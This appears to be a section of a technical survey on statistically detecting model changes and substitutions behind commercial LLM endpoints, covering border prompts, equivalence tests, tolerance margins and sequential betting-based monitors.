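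### Prompts on the border between two answers

When an endpoint returns only text, a tester can still choose a prompt that makes small changes to the model visible. In a 2026 study, Chauvin and colleagues proposed using border prompts (which they call Border Inputs), for which two or more next tokens are nearly tied as the most likely. At temperature 0, the endpoint returns different tokens for the same border prompt on different calls. After a slight change to the weights, one token usually becomes clearly more likely than the others, and the endpoint returns it every time.

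The theory concerns small changes to the weights and looks only at the first token of the answer. Write *h* for the direction of the change in the weights and *J* for the matrix that translates changes in the weights into changes in the logits. The list *Jh* then contains the amount by which each token's logit moves. The signal-to-noise ratio at temperature *T* is

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h)=\frac{1}{T^2}\,(Jh)^{\top}\,\Sigma(\mathbf p)\,(Jh),\qquad \Sigma(\mathbf p)=\mathrm{diag}(\mathbf p)-\mathbf p\mathbf p^{\top}$$

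where **p** is the list of token probabilities. Multiplied out, everything after 1/*T*² is the variance of the logit movements, with each token weighted by its probability. If every logit rises by the same amount, the variance is zero, and the probabilities stay the same. With only two possible tokens, with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, and a change that moves the gap between their logits by *d*, the formula becomes

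$$\mathrm{SNR}^2=\frac{p(1-p)\,d^2}{T^2}$$

Chauvin and colleagues prove that for small changes, the power of the best possible test depends only on the number of samples, the size of the change and this signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). Doubling SNR² halves the number of samples needed.

Lowering the temperature makes 1/*T*² larger, which amplifies any movement in the logits, but it also concentrates probability on the top token, which makes *p*(1 − *p*) smaller. The table shows SNR² for *d* = 1.

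| Temperature | Two tokens exactly tied | Logits one apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.0000008 |

If the two tokens are tied, *p* stays at one half, so the ratio grows without limit as the temperature falls. If their logits differ, the second token's probability shrinks exponentially, which soon outweighs the growth of 1/*T*². At temperature 0.05, the second token in the last column appears about twice in a billion draws, and it would still almost never appear after a small change to the weights. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, for any number of tokens, as the temperature approaches zero, the ratio goes to zero if one token has the highest logit, and to infinity if several share it, for almost every direction of change.

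Lowering the temperature can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose an update moves the logit gap between two tied tokens by 0.1, and the tester already knows that they were tied. Detecting the change 80% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate, takes about 2,500 answers at temperature 1 and about 25 at temperature 0.1.

Chauvin and colleagues found many exact ties between logits on real services, although such ties should almost never occur because logits can take a huge range of values. They attribute the ties to rounding and to variation between identical requests.

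### Finding the prompts and testing with them

The search for border prompts needs no access to the model's internals. The tester sends a large number of one-token prompts at temperature 0, three times each, and keeps those that return more than one distinct first token. When two tokens are exactly tied, all three samples match a quarter of the time, so the search misses some border prompts, but more repeats would waste calls on the many prompts that are not on a border. If 2% of candidates are border prompts, finding one takes about 199 calls on average with up to three samples per prompt, and 227 with up to four. Four is better only if more than three-quarters of candidates are border prompts. In Chauvin and colleagues' laboratory tests, between 0.5% and 6% of 20,000 candidates were border prompts, depending on the model.

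After the search, the tester samples each border prompt 50 times and records which tokens the model returns. Later checks repeat each prompt a few times. Under the simplest rule, support mismatch, the tester reports a change if either set of answers contains a token that the other lacks.

Chauvin and colleagues bound the errors of this rule on the assumption that tied tokens are equally likely. Suppose the model has not changed and *k* tokens are tied, with *n*₁ reference samples and *n*₂ new ones. A false alarm requires at least one of the two sets to miss a token, so its probability is at most

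$$k\left(1-\frac1k\right)^{n_1}+k\left(1-\frac1k\right)^{n_2}$$

If the model has changed, let *q*₁ be the share of the old model's tied tokens that the new model also returns, and *q*₂ the share of the new model's tokens that the old model also returned. The rule can miss the change only if every sample is a token that both models return, which has a probability of at most *q*₁ to the power *n*₁ times *q*₂ to the power *n*₂.

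With two tied tokens, 50 reference samples and three new ones, the reference set almost certainly contains both tokens. If the update leaves only one of them, *q*₁ is one half, and the probability of missing the change is at most one in 2⁵⁰. But false alarms are common, because three samples from an unchanged model all return the same token with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 0.25, and the rule then reports a change. Using five prompts and reporting a change if any of them shows a mismatch would raise the false alarm rate to 76%.

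Chauvin and colleagues instead measure the total variation distance between the old and new answers to each prompt and average it over five prompts. If the 50 reference answers split evenly between two tokens, three identical new answers give a distance of 0.5, while a two-to-one split gives 1/6. An unchanged model averages 0.25, and a model that now gives only one token per prompt averages 0.5. If the tester reports a change only when at least four of the five prompts each return a single token, an unchanged model causes a false alarm 1.6% of the time. Requiring all five lowers this to 0.1%, but the test then misses an update that leaves one prompt on the border.

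In practice, many near-ties are not evenly split. Samples for the prompt about Richard Feynman, for example, split 992 to 8 between two tokens. Three samples would miss the rarer token 98% of the time, so the search would seldom find such a prompt, and the error bounds would not apply to it.

### Results on the benchmark and on live services

For the 2026 study, Chauvin and colleagues expanded TinyChange to nine models of up to 9 billion parameters and to much smaller changes. Border prompts scored 0.9 with fifteen one-token requests an hour, three for each of five prompts. This cost $2.20 a year, while the MMD test at temperature 0 scored 0.88 at $67 a year. On models changed by a single step of fine-tuning, border prompts scored 0.87. Log-probability tracking still performed slightly better, so it remains the stronger choice for endpoints that return log-probabilities. Spreading the budget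 over several prompts also helped, as ten samples from each of five prompts outperformed 50 samples from one.

A score of 0.9 is good for a monitor that prompts a closer look, but too low to support an accusation after a single check. Hourly checks would also multiply the false alarms.

Chauvin and colleagues then searched 131 commercial endpoints, which served 78 models from 34 providers. With up to 2,000 candidate prompts, they found at least one border prompt for 102 endpoints (78%) and at least five for 91 (69%). Three of the 102 served reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and yielded a border prompt only when the researchers paid for extra reasoning tokens with every request. All 131 endpoints were relatively cheap, so these percentages may not hold for the most expensive models.

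The earlier monitoring trial used a separate set of 93 endpoints, 53 of which had at least one border prompt. Chauvin and colleagues recorded 50 reference answers per prompt, then sampled each prompt three times a day for 23 days. They reported a change if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this rule, which cannot confirm a change in the first or last four days of the trial. At these endpoints' prices, hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 a year each, and the initial search cost less than a cent.

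One of the eight changes is directly confirmed. The provider Together AI announced in its public changelog that requests for Mistral 7B would go to a different model, Ministral 3 14B, from January 29, 2026. Two others affected DeepSeek V3 endpoints at the providers Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together had redirected requests for the same model to a newer version on January 23, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud may have made a similar swap. The causes of the other five changes are unknown.

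### Where border prompts fail

The method fails when an endpoint does not return a model's intermediate reasoning steps, because a reasoning model produces its first tokens in those steps and the tester cannot see which token came first. This happened with two endpoints on Amazon's Bedrock service, which served OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. For endpoints that do return the steps, the method compares the first word of the reasoning. However, some models return no visible text until they have written hundreds of reasoning tokens, and the tester pays for these tokens on every call.

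The method also depends on a temperature setting near zero, which some newer endpoints ignore. At higher temperatures, more prompts return several different tokens, but many of these prompts are not close to a tie and are less sensitive to changes. At temperature 0, some services always return the same token. DeepSeek's own endpoint for its V3.2 model gave no border prompts in 15,000 requests, although other providers' endpoints for the same model gave dozens. If a provider removed the rounding differences between identical requests, as engineers at Thinking Machines propose, most border prompts would probably disappear.

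Each endpoint needs its own search for border prompts. A border prompt for one endpoint has 2.4 times the odds of being one for another endpoint that serves the same model, but only 1.07 times the odds, barely above chance, for an endpoint that serves a different model. A list of prompts from one model is therefore of little use for another. Because the prompts are so sensitive, they may also stop working after the change they detect.

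*What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), a study of resellers, points out that border prompts also cannot show which model an endpoint serves, because they only detect changes from a baseline. If a reseller had already substituted a cheaper model before the tester searched for border prompts, the tester would record the substitute's answers as the reference, and the test would raise an alarm only when the reseller switched to the genuine model.

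## Showing that two models are close enough

The tests described so far start from the null hypothesis that two endpoints behave identically and measure the evidence against it. A customer who wants to move to a cheaper endpoint needs evidence that any difference is too small to matter. Failing to reject equality does not provide this evidence, because a test with a small sample can miss a difference that matters. With a large sample, a test can reject equality even when the difference is too small to matter.

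An equality test with a small sample can miss large differences. If one endpoint answers 42 to a prompt 80% of the time and the other does so 40% of the time, a test with five answers from each misses the difference 86% of the time. If passing counted as proof of equality, a provider could make equality easier to prove by collecting fewer answers.

A very large sample causes the reverse problem, because services that run the same weights still differ slightly. With enough samples, an equality test will reject nearly any such pair, even if no user could notice the difference. The result for two nearly identical services therefore depends mostly on how many samples the tester collected. To test whether they are close enough, the tester first has to declare a tolerance margin.

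### How identical weights give different answers

The second premise depends on how much the outputs of identical weights vary in use. Thinking Machines attributes the variation to changes in how many requests a server processes together, and rejects the common explanation that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. A server that receives the same set of requests returns the same results, but no customer controls what the others send. The company's engineers rewrote the main routines so that the order of additions no longer depends on how many requests are processed together. All 1,000 completions of the prompt about Richard Feynman were then identical. The new routines are slower. In a separate speed test, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the best version of the new routines. A different processor or software version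 can still change the results.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how differences in hardware and batch size affect accuracy. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature 0 in 12 setups, combining two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's answers diverged between setups on more than 90% of 500 math problems. With 32-bit numbers, only 2.2% diverged. The 16-bit model's accuracy on these problems had a standard deviation of only about 1 point across the setups, so most of the divergence did not affect whether the answer was right. On the 2024 AIME, a math competition, the standard deviation was about 9 points, partly because the set has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points.

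At temperature 0.7, the 16-bit models' accuracy on the 500 problems, averaged over four runs, had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.6 points across setups. Yuan and colleagues attribute this largely to rounding, but averages of four random runs would probably vary by a similar amount without any rounding, so these figures do not separate the effect of rounding from that of random sampling. *Beyond Reproducibility* avoids this problem by measuring token probabilities instead of text. It found that its four models' probabilities varied by similar amounts from run to run. Because the output distribution itself shifts, raising the temperature does not make the distributions exactly equal.

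Tests differ in how small a shift they can detect. A tester who counts sampled tokens needs tens of thousands of answers to detect a one-percentage-point change in a token's probability, so a test with 250 answers would usually miss it. But small shifts add up over long texts, as they did for the two serving programs that ran the same weights.

### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test reverses the hypotheses. Let Δ be the true difference in accuracy between the endpoint and the reference model on some kind of question, and let *m* be the tolerance margin:

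$$H_0:\ |\Delta|\ge m\qquad\qquad H_1:\ |\Delta|<m$$

*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) explains that the reversal puts the burden of proof on whoever claims equivalence.

The standard procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST). One tries to rule out a difference of −*m* or lower, and the other a difference of +*m* or higher. The tester declares equivalence only if both succeed, so the larger of the two p-values determines the result, as *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) sets out. At the 0.05 level, this amounts to checking that a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −*m* and +*m*. The interval is 90% instead of the usual 95% because each test leaves out 5% at one end.

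Suppose the reference model and the endpoint answer the same 2,000 questions, and the margin is 2 percentage points. The reference alone is right on 130 questions and the endpoint alone on 110. The churn, the share of questions on which exactly one of the two models is correct, is 240/2,000, or 12%. The difference in accuracy is only 20/2,000, or 1 point, because most of the changes cancel out. With churn *c*, observed difference *d* and *n* questions, the standard error of the difference is

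$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{c-d^2}{n}}$$

which is 0.77 points here. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the observed difference. The table compares this result with one from 8,000 questions that has the same proportions.

| | 2,000 questions | 8,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reference is right | 130 | 520 |
| Only the endpoint is right | 110 | 440 |
| Difference in accuracy | 1 point | 1 point |
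| 90% interval for the difference | −0.3 to 2.3 points | 0.4 to 1.6 points |
| p-value of the equality test | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| p-value of the equivalence test | 0.10 | 0.005 |

With 2,000 questions, the tester can conclude neither that the accuracies differ nor that they are equivalent to within 2 points. With 8,000, the tester can conclude both, because the difference is real but smaller than 2 points. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports a similar case, comparing people's ratings of a small model that adjusts sound settings with their ratings of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229 points on a five-point scale, which excludes zero but lies within the equivalence margin of 0.25.

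The sample size must count only independent observations. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, warns against treating a million data packets from one simulated network as a million experiments. Similarly, ten answers to each of 200 questions count as 200 observations, not 2,000, so the tester should average the ten answers to each question and analyze the 200 averages. Krishnamachari also advises running the systems under the same conditions and in shuffled order. For endpoints, that means sending each question to both at about the same time, since server load varies over the day.

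### Tolerant testing

Theorists study a related problem in which the burden of proof falls on the other side. A tolerant test assumes that two distributions are close and rejects only if they are clearly further apart:

$$H_0:\ d(P,P_0)\le\varepsilon_0\qquad\qquad H_1:\ d(P,P_0)\ge\varepsilon_1$$

Here *d* is a distance such as the total variation distance, *P*₀ is the reference distribution, ε₀ is the tolerance, and ε₁ is a larger distance that the test should detect. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (Kania, Manole and colleagues, 2026) is motivated by particle physics. Physicists compare collider data with simulations they know to be slightly wrong, and they don't want to announce a simulation error as a discovery.

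An auditor who might accuse a provider also has reason to tolerate small differences. The 2024 audit of Llama endpoints did this more simply, by accepting either the 32-bit or the 16-bit weights as legitimate. A tolerant test protects honest providers from accusations over trivial differences, but failing to reject is no better proof of closeness than in an equality test. Someone who wants to vouch for an endpoint needs the equivalence test.

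Larger tolerances can require a larger gap between ε₀ and ε₁. Suppose the auditor knows the reference probabilities of 100 possible answers and draws 10,000 answers from the endpoint. By a result of Canonne and colleagues that Kania and colleagues build on, and ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the gap has to be about 0.03 for any tolerance up to 0.01, the same as for a test of exact equality. At a tolerance of 0.04 the gap doubles to 0.06, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.1, which is about the error of estimating the distance directly.

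Two tests can be equally good as equality tests but not as tolerant tests. Kania and colleagues analyze a simplified problem in which the tester has noisy measurements of many quantities and wants to know whether all the quantities are zero. Summing the squares of the measurements, as the chi-squared test does, and summing their absolute values work equally well as equality tests, up to constant factors. With 10,000 quantities, however, the sum of absolute values can tolerate deviations about ten times as large before it loses power.

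### How many questions an equivalence test needs

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of questions that both models should answer, assuming that their true accuracies are equal:

$$n=\frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,c}{m^2}$$

For tests at the 0.05 level with 80% power, the *z* values from the normal distribution are 1.645 and 0.842, which sum to 2.487. With 12% churn and a margin of 2 points, the formula gives 2.487² × 0.12/0.02², or 1,855 questions. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the number of questions to 7,420.

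These numbers are too low for the stated power. The value 0.842 gives each one-sided test an 80% chance of success. When the true difference is zero, one test fails in 20% of trials and the other fails in a different 20%, so both succeed only 60% of the time. For an 80% chance that both succeed, each test needs a 90% chance of success, so 1.282 should replace 0.842.

| Margin | Singh's formula | With 80% power for both tests together |
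|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 825 | 1,142 |
| 2 points | 1,855 | 2,570 |
| 1 point | 7,420 | 10,277 |

The test needs even more questions if the models' accuracies truly differ. If they differ by 1 point and the margin is 2 points, it needs about 7,420 questions for 80% power. That number grows without limit as the true difference approaches the margin.

The formula depends on the churn but not on the difficulty of the questions. Singh found a typical churn of 14% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 4.8% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. By the same formula, a 2-point margin requires 2,164 questions on MMLU but only 749 on GPQA, although GPQA is harder. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, add no noise to the comparison. If each model answered a separate set of questions, this advantage would disappear and the required number would rise from 1,855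 to 7,722.

### What published claims of equivalence report

Singh also measured how often published evidence supports such claims. The data came from public question-by-question results for compressed models and their originals, with 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. Across 1,707 comparisons of a model pair on one task, the median churn was 12% and the median difference in accuracy 2.2 points, so churn was about five times the net difference. (The median of the individual ratios is lower, at 3.85.)

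Only 7% of the comparisons established equivalence within 2 points. Another 71% established neither equivalence nor a significant difference, like the example with 2,000 questions. Most of the comparisons involve volunteers' compressed copies of models from 2023, and the rest come from a single company, so the sample does not represent compressed models in general. The company's newer copies had about a third of the churn, but 78% of their comparisons were still inconclusive.

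Singh then audited 17 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original, taken from research papers, official model descriptions and software vendors' documentation. One was ineligible, and none of the other 16 had a margin declared in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a measured result rather than a tolerance. None of the 16 sources released question-by-question results for the tasks behind the claim, so outsiders could not run the equivalence test.

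Five of the 16 sources reported too little for any numerical assessment. Ten of the remaining 11 used comfortably more questions than a 2-point margin requires, even after the correction for power. The exception was the paper that introduced the compression method GPTQ, which used 1,838 questions where Singh's formula required 2,010. That result depends on an assumed churn rate, because the paper reported none. The main problem was therefore incomplete reporting, and Singh does not call any of the claims false.

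The scoring rule can affect measured accuracy more than the choice of model does. In one of Singh's runs, a model scored 23% or 57% on math word problems, depending on which of two standard methods was used to extract the final answer from the same replies. The stricter method rejected answers written as "$18" because of the dollar sign. Anyone who tests two endpoints for equivalence has to score both by the same rule, and should check whether that rule penalizes one endpoint's formatting.

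### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model and its original had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of these they did not get all the same questions right. In the most extreme case, each model got 85 of 198 geography questions right, including 34 that the other got wrong.

An equality test on accuracy gives a p-value of 1 here. An equivalence test with a 2-point margin fails, but only because the small sample makes the 90% interval about ±7 points wide. If the same proportions held over 2,400 questions, the interval would shrink to just under ±2 points and the models would pass. That result would be correct, since their average accuracies are equal, even though exactly one of the models is right on a third of the questions.

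Churn doesn't matter to someone who needs only the average, such as a company that counts how many support questions a chatbot resolves. But suppose a clinic knows which kinds of question its current model gets wrong and has staff check those answers. With the new model, 34 of the errors would be on questions the old model got right, which nobody checks. The clinic therefore needs a second margin, for churn. Churn can't be negative, so a single one-sided test is enough. If 72 of 1,000 questions change, the upper 95% confidence limit is about 8.5%, which is within a margin of 10% but not 8%.

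Even a single model has some churn when it answers the same questions twice. If it gets a question right 80% of the time, two independent attempts will differ in correctness 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The tester should therefore run the reference model twice at the intended settings and set the margin above the churn between those runs. Churn does not measure how many mistakes two models share, because it leaves out the questions that both get wrong.

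The problem is worst when two models' scores are very close. Singh compressed four models with GPTQ and with AWQ, another popular method, and compared the two copies of each model on two sets of questions. In the median comparison, churn was 12.7 times the net difference. In one comparison, the copies' scores were 0.58 points apart, but on 17.7% of 1,000 math problems, one copy was right and the other was wrong. Both methods use sample texts to decide how to round the weights, and in five of the eight comparisons, changing the sample changed which method scored higher.

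### Choosing the quantity and the margin

Whoever would be harmed by a wrong decision should set the margin before seeing the results. A customer knows how much harm an extra error does, while a provider has an interest in a wide margin. Providers do set their own standards. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* refers to "strict equivalence standards" for running Claude on three families of chips, but describes bugs that degraded answers despite them. A customer can check a service against a standard only if the standard specifies a quantity and a number.

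Accuracy on the customer's own tasks is the easiest quantity to interpret, but measuring it requires questions with known answers. If it matters which questions the model gets wrong, the test needs a margin for churn as well.

Bounding the total variation distance gives a much stronger guarantee, because it limits the gap in pass rates on every possible check of an answer. This works for prompts with a few possible answers, such as a multiple-choice letter, but not for long texts. A margin wide enough to accept the two serving programs, which were 0.586 apart, would also accept endpoints whose pass rates differ by more than 50 percentage points. Practical sample sizes are also too small to show that two models' distributions of long texts are close.

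The MMD is easier to estimate, but its values have no meaning outside the chosen kernel and prompts. To set the margin, a tester can measure the MMD from the reference model to copies the customer would accept, such as the same weights on other hardware, and to copies the customer would reject, then choose a value between the two. The tester then estimates the MMD on each of many prompts and checks that the upper 95% confidence limit of the average MMD is below the margin. Shuffling the labels can't provide a p-value here because it simulates equal distributions, while the null hypothesis is that the distributions differ by at least the margin. Passing the test shows closeness only in the features that the kernel measures.

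### Is every margin arbitrary?

Critics can fairly ask why a difference of 2 points should be acceptable when 2.1 is not, and small changes to a margin do change verdicts. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of AI math tutors, highlights three comparisons. One passes at a margin of 5 points, and all three pass at 10. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares designs for language models that send each token through only part of the network. Five of ten pairs are equivalent at a margin of 0.02 in training loss, and all ten are equivalent at 0.03.

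A test for exact equality also has a margin, which is zero, and identical weights on two machines can fail it. Testers can make the choice of margin less arbitrary by reporting the smallest margin at which the equivalence test would pass. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) does this alongside a margin of 0.02 that it fixed beforehand. The smallest passing margin is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval. It is 2.3 points in the example with 2,000 questions and 1.6 with 8,000. Readers can compare it with the largest difference they would accept.

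Fixing the margin in advance also guards against a subtler error, which Singh made and corrected. At one stage, the audit treated the largest difference each source reported as the margin that source had claimed, and five claims appeared to have used too few questions. This was a mistake because a reported difference is a measured result, not the largest difference the source would accept. When Singh returned to the 2-point margin in the original plan, only the GPTQ paper had used too few questions.

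Some researchers derive the margin from the spread of scores. The translation study allowed 3 points on a 100-point scale, about a fifth of a standard deviation, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that. The audio study set its margin at 0.25, rejecting a common rule of half a standard deviation, which would have given 0.44. Such rules make a margin easier to defend, but the spread of scores does not measure how much a difference matters to the user.

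Two quantities from the intended use give a better basis for the margin. The difference between repeated runs of the reference model sets a lower limit, because a stricter margin would reject the model as a substitute for itself. In the training-loss study, for example, two training runs of the same design differed by 0.013 only because they started from different random numbers. The smallest loss of quality that would change the customer's decision sets an upper limit. Statistics can't determine that limit, because it depends on how much a loss of quality matters to the customer.

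Sometimes the lower limit on the margin is above the upper limit. For example, one model's accuracy on the AIME problems had a standard deviation of 9 points across hardware setups. A customer who cannot accept a 5-point drop on those problems needs more problems or more consistent hardware before any margin will work.

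## Testing the same service repeatedly over time

An equality or equivalence test evaluates a service only at the time of sampling. The provider can change the model an hour later, so a customer who depends on the service has to keep testing, and each test adds another chance of error. Hourly testing means 8,760 tests a year, which at the 0.05 level can produce about 438 false alarms even if the service never changes.

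A common industry practice is to repeat a 0.05-level test on the latest scores every time a new score arrives. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) found that this practice raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. When Li introduced a change, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change.

Collecting more data after an inconclusive result and testing again also raises the false-positive rate. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) gives the example of a trial that tests 100 participants, finds no significant effect, adds more participants and then rejects the null hypothesis. The 5% error rate holds only if the sample size is fixed beforehand, and the second test adds another chance of a false rejection.

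### Stricter thresholds and persistent changes

The simplest way to limit false alarms across repeated tests is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests. For a year of hourly tests, the threshold becomes 0.05/8,760, or about 0.000006, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. To detect the same change 80% of the time, each test needs about 3.7 times as many answers as it would at a threshold of 0.05. A permutation test also needs at least 175,000 shuffles to produce a p-value as small as 0.000006.

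In their log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues chose a strict threshold by judgment. They monitored their endpoints for a combined 42.8 years. Over that time, hourly tests at the 0.05 level could have raised about 18,700 false alarms, while their rule reported 37 changes. But the rule requires the probabilities of the listed tokens to change by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so it misses the small changes that the same method detects in the laboratory. Its false alarm rate is also unknown.

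Another remedy is to report a change only if it persists, as the border-prompt trial did with its four-day rule. If hourly tests at the 0.05 level were independent, two rejections in a row would occur by chance about 22 times a year, and three in a row about once. But testers often compare every new sample with one stored baseline, and an unlucky baseline makes later tests more likely to reject. With a baseline the same size as each new sample, two rejections in a row would occur by chance about 80 times a year. Persistence rules also delay every alarm and miss faults that the provider repairs before the waiting period ends.

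### Testing by betting

Sequential tests let the tester look at the data as often as they like. In one version, called testing by betting, the tester starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis on each new answer. The bets must be fair, meaning that wealth cannot grow on average if the null hypothesis is true, and they can never push wealth below zero. The tester rejects the null hypothesis when wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted false alarm rate, so the threshold is 20 when α is 0.05.

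A wealth of 20 is enough because, if nothing has changed, the chance of ever reaching it is at most 1 in 20. If the chance were 10%, a tester who stopped on reaching 20 would finish with an average wealth of at least 2, but fair bets can't raise the average above 1. This limit, known as Ville's inequality, applies to the whole test, so the tester can check after each answer, stop at any time, or continue after an inconclusive result.

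Suppose the reference model answers 42 to a random-number prompt 80% of the time, while the endpoint has changed and now does so 40% of the time. In each round, the tester gets one answer from each and multiplies the wealth by

$$1+0.5\,(x-y)$$

where *x* is 1 if the reference model answers 42 and 0 if it doesn't, and *y* is the same for the endpoint. If the two had the same distribution, *x* − *y* would average zero, so the bet is fair.

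| Round | Reference answers 42 | Endpoint answers 42 | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| 2 | yes | yes | 1 | 1.50 |
| 3 | yes | no | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 | no | yes | 0.5 | 1.13 |
| 5 | yes | no | 1.5 | 1.69 |
| 6 | yes | no | 1.5 | 2.53 |

Suppose round 7 is another loss, and the next 16 rounds bring nine ties and seven wins, with the last win in round 23. The tester's wealth then reaches 21.6, and the tester rejects the null hypothesis. The total over all 23 rounds is 11 wins, 2 losses and 10 ties, which is typical for rates of 80% and 40%.

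The freedom to stop makes the evidence weaker. For the same answers, a one-sided test planned for exactly 23 rounds would give a p-value of 0.011, while the betting test's equivalent is 1/21.6, or 0.046. This bet also loses wealth if the endpoint answers "42" more often than the reference model, so a cautious tester would start with half the wealth on each direction.

### An audit for changes in behavior

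*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a betting-based test of whether a model's behavior has changed in one chosen respect. The tester sends the same prompts to the original and the current model, and a scoring function rates each answer from 0 to 1. The researchers scored toxicity with Perspective API, which estimates the share of readers who would find a text toxic, and translation with BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation.

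If the original model's answer to a prompt scores *b* and the current model's scores *b′*, the wealth is multiplied by

$$S=\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

Here φ is a small neural network whose output stays between −½ and ½. The tester trains it on the scores from earlier rounds, so it learns which differences are worth betting on without seeing the answers it is about to bet on. The tolerance margin ε is the largest distance allowed between the two distributions of scores. Richter and colleagues define this distance as the largest gap in the average of φ that any permitted network could produce. If the true distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which never exceeds *e*<sup>ε</sup>, so wealth still can't grow on average.

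The tolerance lowers the wealth after every bet, compared with a test that has no tolerance. At ε = 0.0038 the reduction is about 0.4% per prompt, which compounds to a factor of about 45 over 1,000 prompts.

In their first experiments, Richter and colleagues set ε to zero. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on 50,000 unsafe answers and saved each model at ten stages of training. They then tested each stage against its original on prompts that tend to draw toxic replies, using up to 2,000 prompts per test. For Llama, the test detected even the stages closest to the original in almost 80% of 48 repetitions, and it needed fewer prompts to detect more distant stages. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the false positive rate stayed below 5% even after 4,000 prompts.

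Richter and colleagues also ran an ordinary two-sample test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, after every batch of 25 prompts. It raised false alarms in 8.3% of runs for two of the three models and in none for the third, while the betting test's highest rate for any model was 4.2%. Each model had 24 runs, so 8.3% is two false alarms and 4.2% is one. These results agree with the theory, but there are far too few false alarms to show how much repeated testing inflates the error.

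For the tolerance experiments, the researchers trained five copies of Llama 3 8B on harmless tasks such as writing code and classifying text. All five became more toxic on average. When the tolerance was 0.0038, the distance between the original model and itself under different sampling settings, the test flagged every copy in all 24 runs. It detected each copy less often as the tolerance approached that copy's estimated distance from the original. For one copy, the test gave false alarms in 3 of 24 runs at two tolerance values. Three or more false alarms would happen about 12% of the time if the true rate were 5%, so this is weak evidence of a fault in the test.

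In the translation experiment, the tolerance was the distance between Llama 3 8B with a plain prompt and the same model with worked examples in its prompt. The test separated Llama from Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model, in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts. A repeat with larger models shows that the tolerance can strongly affect the result. Worked examples raised Llama 3 70B's average BLEU score from 0.079 to 0.121, which set the tolerance at 0.06. The test then found no difference between Llama with the plain prompt and Aya 23 35B in up to 600 prompts, although Aya's score of 0.123 was more than 50% higher than Llama's.

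The distance is also hard to interpret. When Richter and colleagues estimated it for heavily altered models, the estimate kept rising as they trained the network on more data, up to the full dataset. A tolerance is therefore meaningful only for a particular network and amount of training data. The researchers add that the test needs a good scoring function, which may not exist for behaviors such as deception, and that it isn't designed to find a hidden trigger that ordinary prompts never set off.

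### Sequential detectors for long-running services

Richter and colleagues ask whether two models differ, but a monitor must detect a change that may come after months of stability. A simple betting test does this badly because a tester who keeps making the same bet loses money while nothing changes. In the example with 42, a month of hourly rounds without a change would typically reduce the wealth to less than a trillionth of its starting value. Detecting the change would then take about 260 rounds instead of about 22. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026), a paper on monitoring whether a model's stated probabilities stay accurate, reports a similar weakness after long stable periods.

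Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by starting a new bet with a wealth of 1 at every step and adding up the wealth of all the bets. If *M* is the total, the update is

$$M_t=(1+M_{t-1})\times(\text{multiplier at step } t)$$

Old losses no longer matter because a new bet is always about to start, but the guarantee is weaker. It ensures only that the average time to a false alarm is at least as many steps as the threshold. A threshold of 20 allows a false alarm every 20 steps on average, so an hourly monitor that should average no more than one a year needs a threshold of 8,760. The method also needs a sample from before any change to work out which bets are fair. The guarantee becomes exact only as that sample grows, but in the researchers' experiments 30 examples were enough to control false alarms effectively.

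*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that checks commercial endpoints for changes. Every few hours it sends 800 short requests, embeds the answers and compares them with a stored baseline, using the energy distance and a permutation test. It then combines the p-values over time by treating each test as a bet that the endpoint has changed, so growing wealth is evidence of a change. One standard method multiplies the wealth by 1/(2√p) after each test, a factor that averages 1 if nothing has changed. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, so two in a row are enough to pass 20, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. This guarantee requires each p-value to be valid given the earlier ones, which may not hold when every test uses the same baseline.

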